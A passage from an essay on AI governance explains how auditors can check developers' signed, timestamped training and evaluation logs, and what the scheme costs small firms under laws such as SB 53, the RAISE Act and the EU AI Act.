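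A dishonest developer could use erasure as an excuse to destroy an embarrassing transcript. Each deletion entry should therefore identify the request that led to it, and the auditor should compare the number of deletions with the number of requests. The developer should also log the score separately from the transcript, so that the 0 for item 217 survives if someone has the text deleted. Evaluators usually write the test items themselves, so erasure should rarely affect an evaluation transcript.

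### What this costs a small firm

Small firms already have lighter duties under these laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. The EU lets small and mid-sized firms submit simplified documentation, and under *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the documentation for a general-purpose model depends on its size and risk.

The cryptography costs little. Software for hashing and signing is free, and even at €1 each, 90 timestamps would cost €90. Germany requires a certified module in electronic cash registers, including those in bakeries and hairdressing salons, most of which are much smaller than any company that trains AI models.

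Staff time is more expensive, because someone has to protect the keys, meet the daily deadline and answer the auditor's requests. A firm that only adapts an existing model could file a signed letter with each release, containing a single digest of its test report and the model's weights. A regulator should require the full scheme only for training runs so large that the extra work is trivial by comparison.

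### The auditor's checks

The auditor should start by writing down the claim to be tested, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, along with the period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. Otherwise the developer can adjust the claim to fit whatever the records turn out to show. Suppose the claim is that R19 used no data from a list of restricted shards. The auditor then works through these checks:

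| | The auditor checks that | A failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | there are 90 daily statements and a closing one, and each contains the digest of the one before | the developer skipped a day or replaced a statement |
| 2 | both signatures on each statement are valid under the registered keys | someone altered the statement or signed it with another key, so it can't yet count against the developer |
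| 3 | every timestamp is earlier than the deadline | the developer had extra time to rewrite that day's log, though the cause may be an outage |
| 4 | the regulator's copy matches the one in the named log, and the log's tree heads are consistent | the developer signed two versions, or the log's operator showed different people different logs |
| 5 | each entry that the auditor picks leads to the signed root | the developer supplied a different entry from the one it logged, or encoded it wrongly |
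| 6 | each entry's number matches its position in the tree, and the totals agree | the developer duplicated or left out entries when it built the tree |
| 7 | the entries agree with reruns and with outside records, such as chip deliveries | an entry is false, some work went unlogged, or the hardware made an error |

The order matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. A false entry is much stronger evidence against the developer if the auditor has already shown that the developer signed the root above it. The first four checks also need no confidential data, so a journalist or a rival could do most of them.

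Suppose the developer changes the score for item 217 in October, after day 37. The first four checks still pass, because the published statements haven't changed. The fifth fails, because the altered entry doesn't produce the root for day 37. The developer could then claim that the auditor invented the altered entry, so the developer should have to sign its answers to the auditor as well as its daily statements.

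An entry that the developer can't or won't open fails the fifth check. If a log is missing altogether, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting that as a separate finding about record-keeping, not as proof that the developer broke the rule.

Marks that verify can also make a record look more trustworthy than it is. A made-up log passes the first six checks as easily as a true one if the developer makes it up on time. Kao proves that, with the hash chain in the medical and financial design, two different logs can't end in the same digest. This property is called "non-equivocation", which sounds as if nobody could show two people different logs, but a developer can still sign both logs.

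For this reason, an auditor should never publish the word "verified" on its own. A useful report on R19 would state that the log has not changed since the daily deadlines, that the developer signed it, and that 300 random entries agreed with reruns. If outside records did not cover all the developer's chips, the report should name the missing records and give a verdict of "undecidable" on the wider claim that the developer used no restricted data in any run that year.
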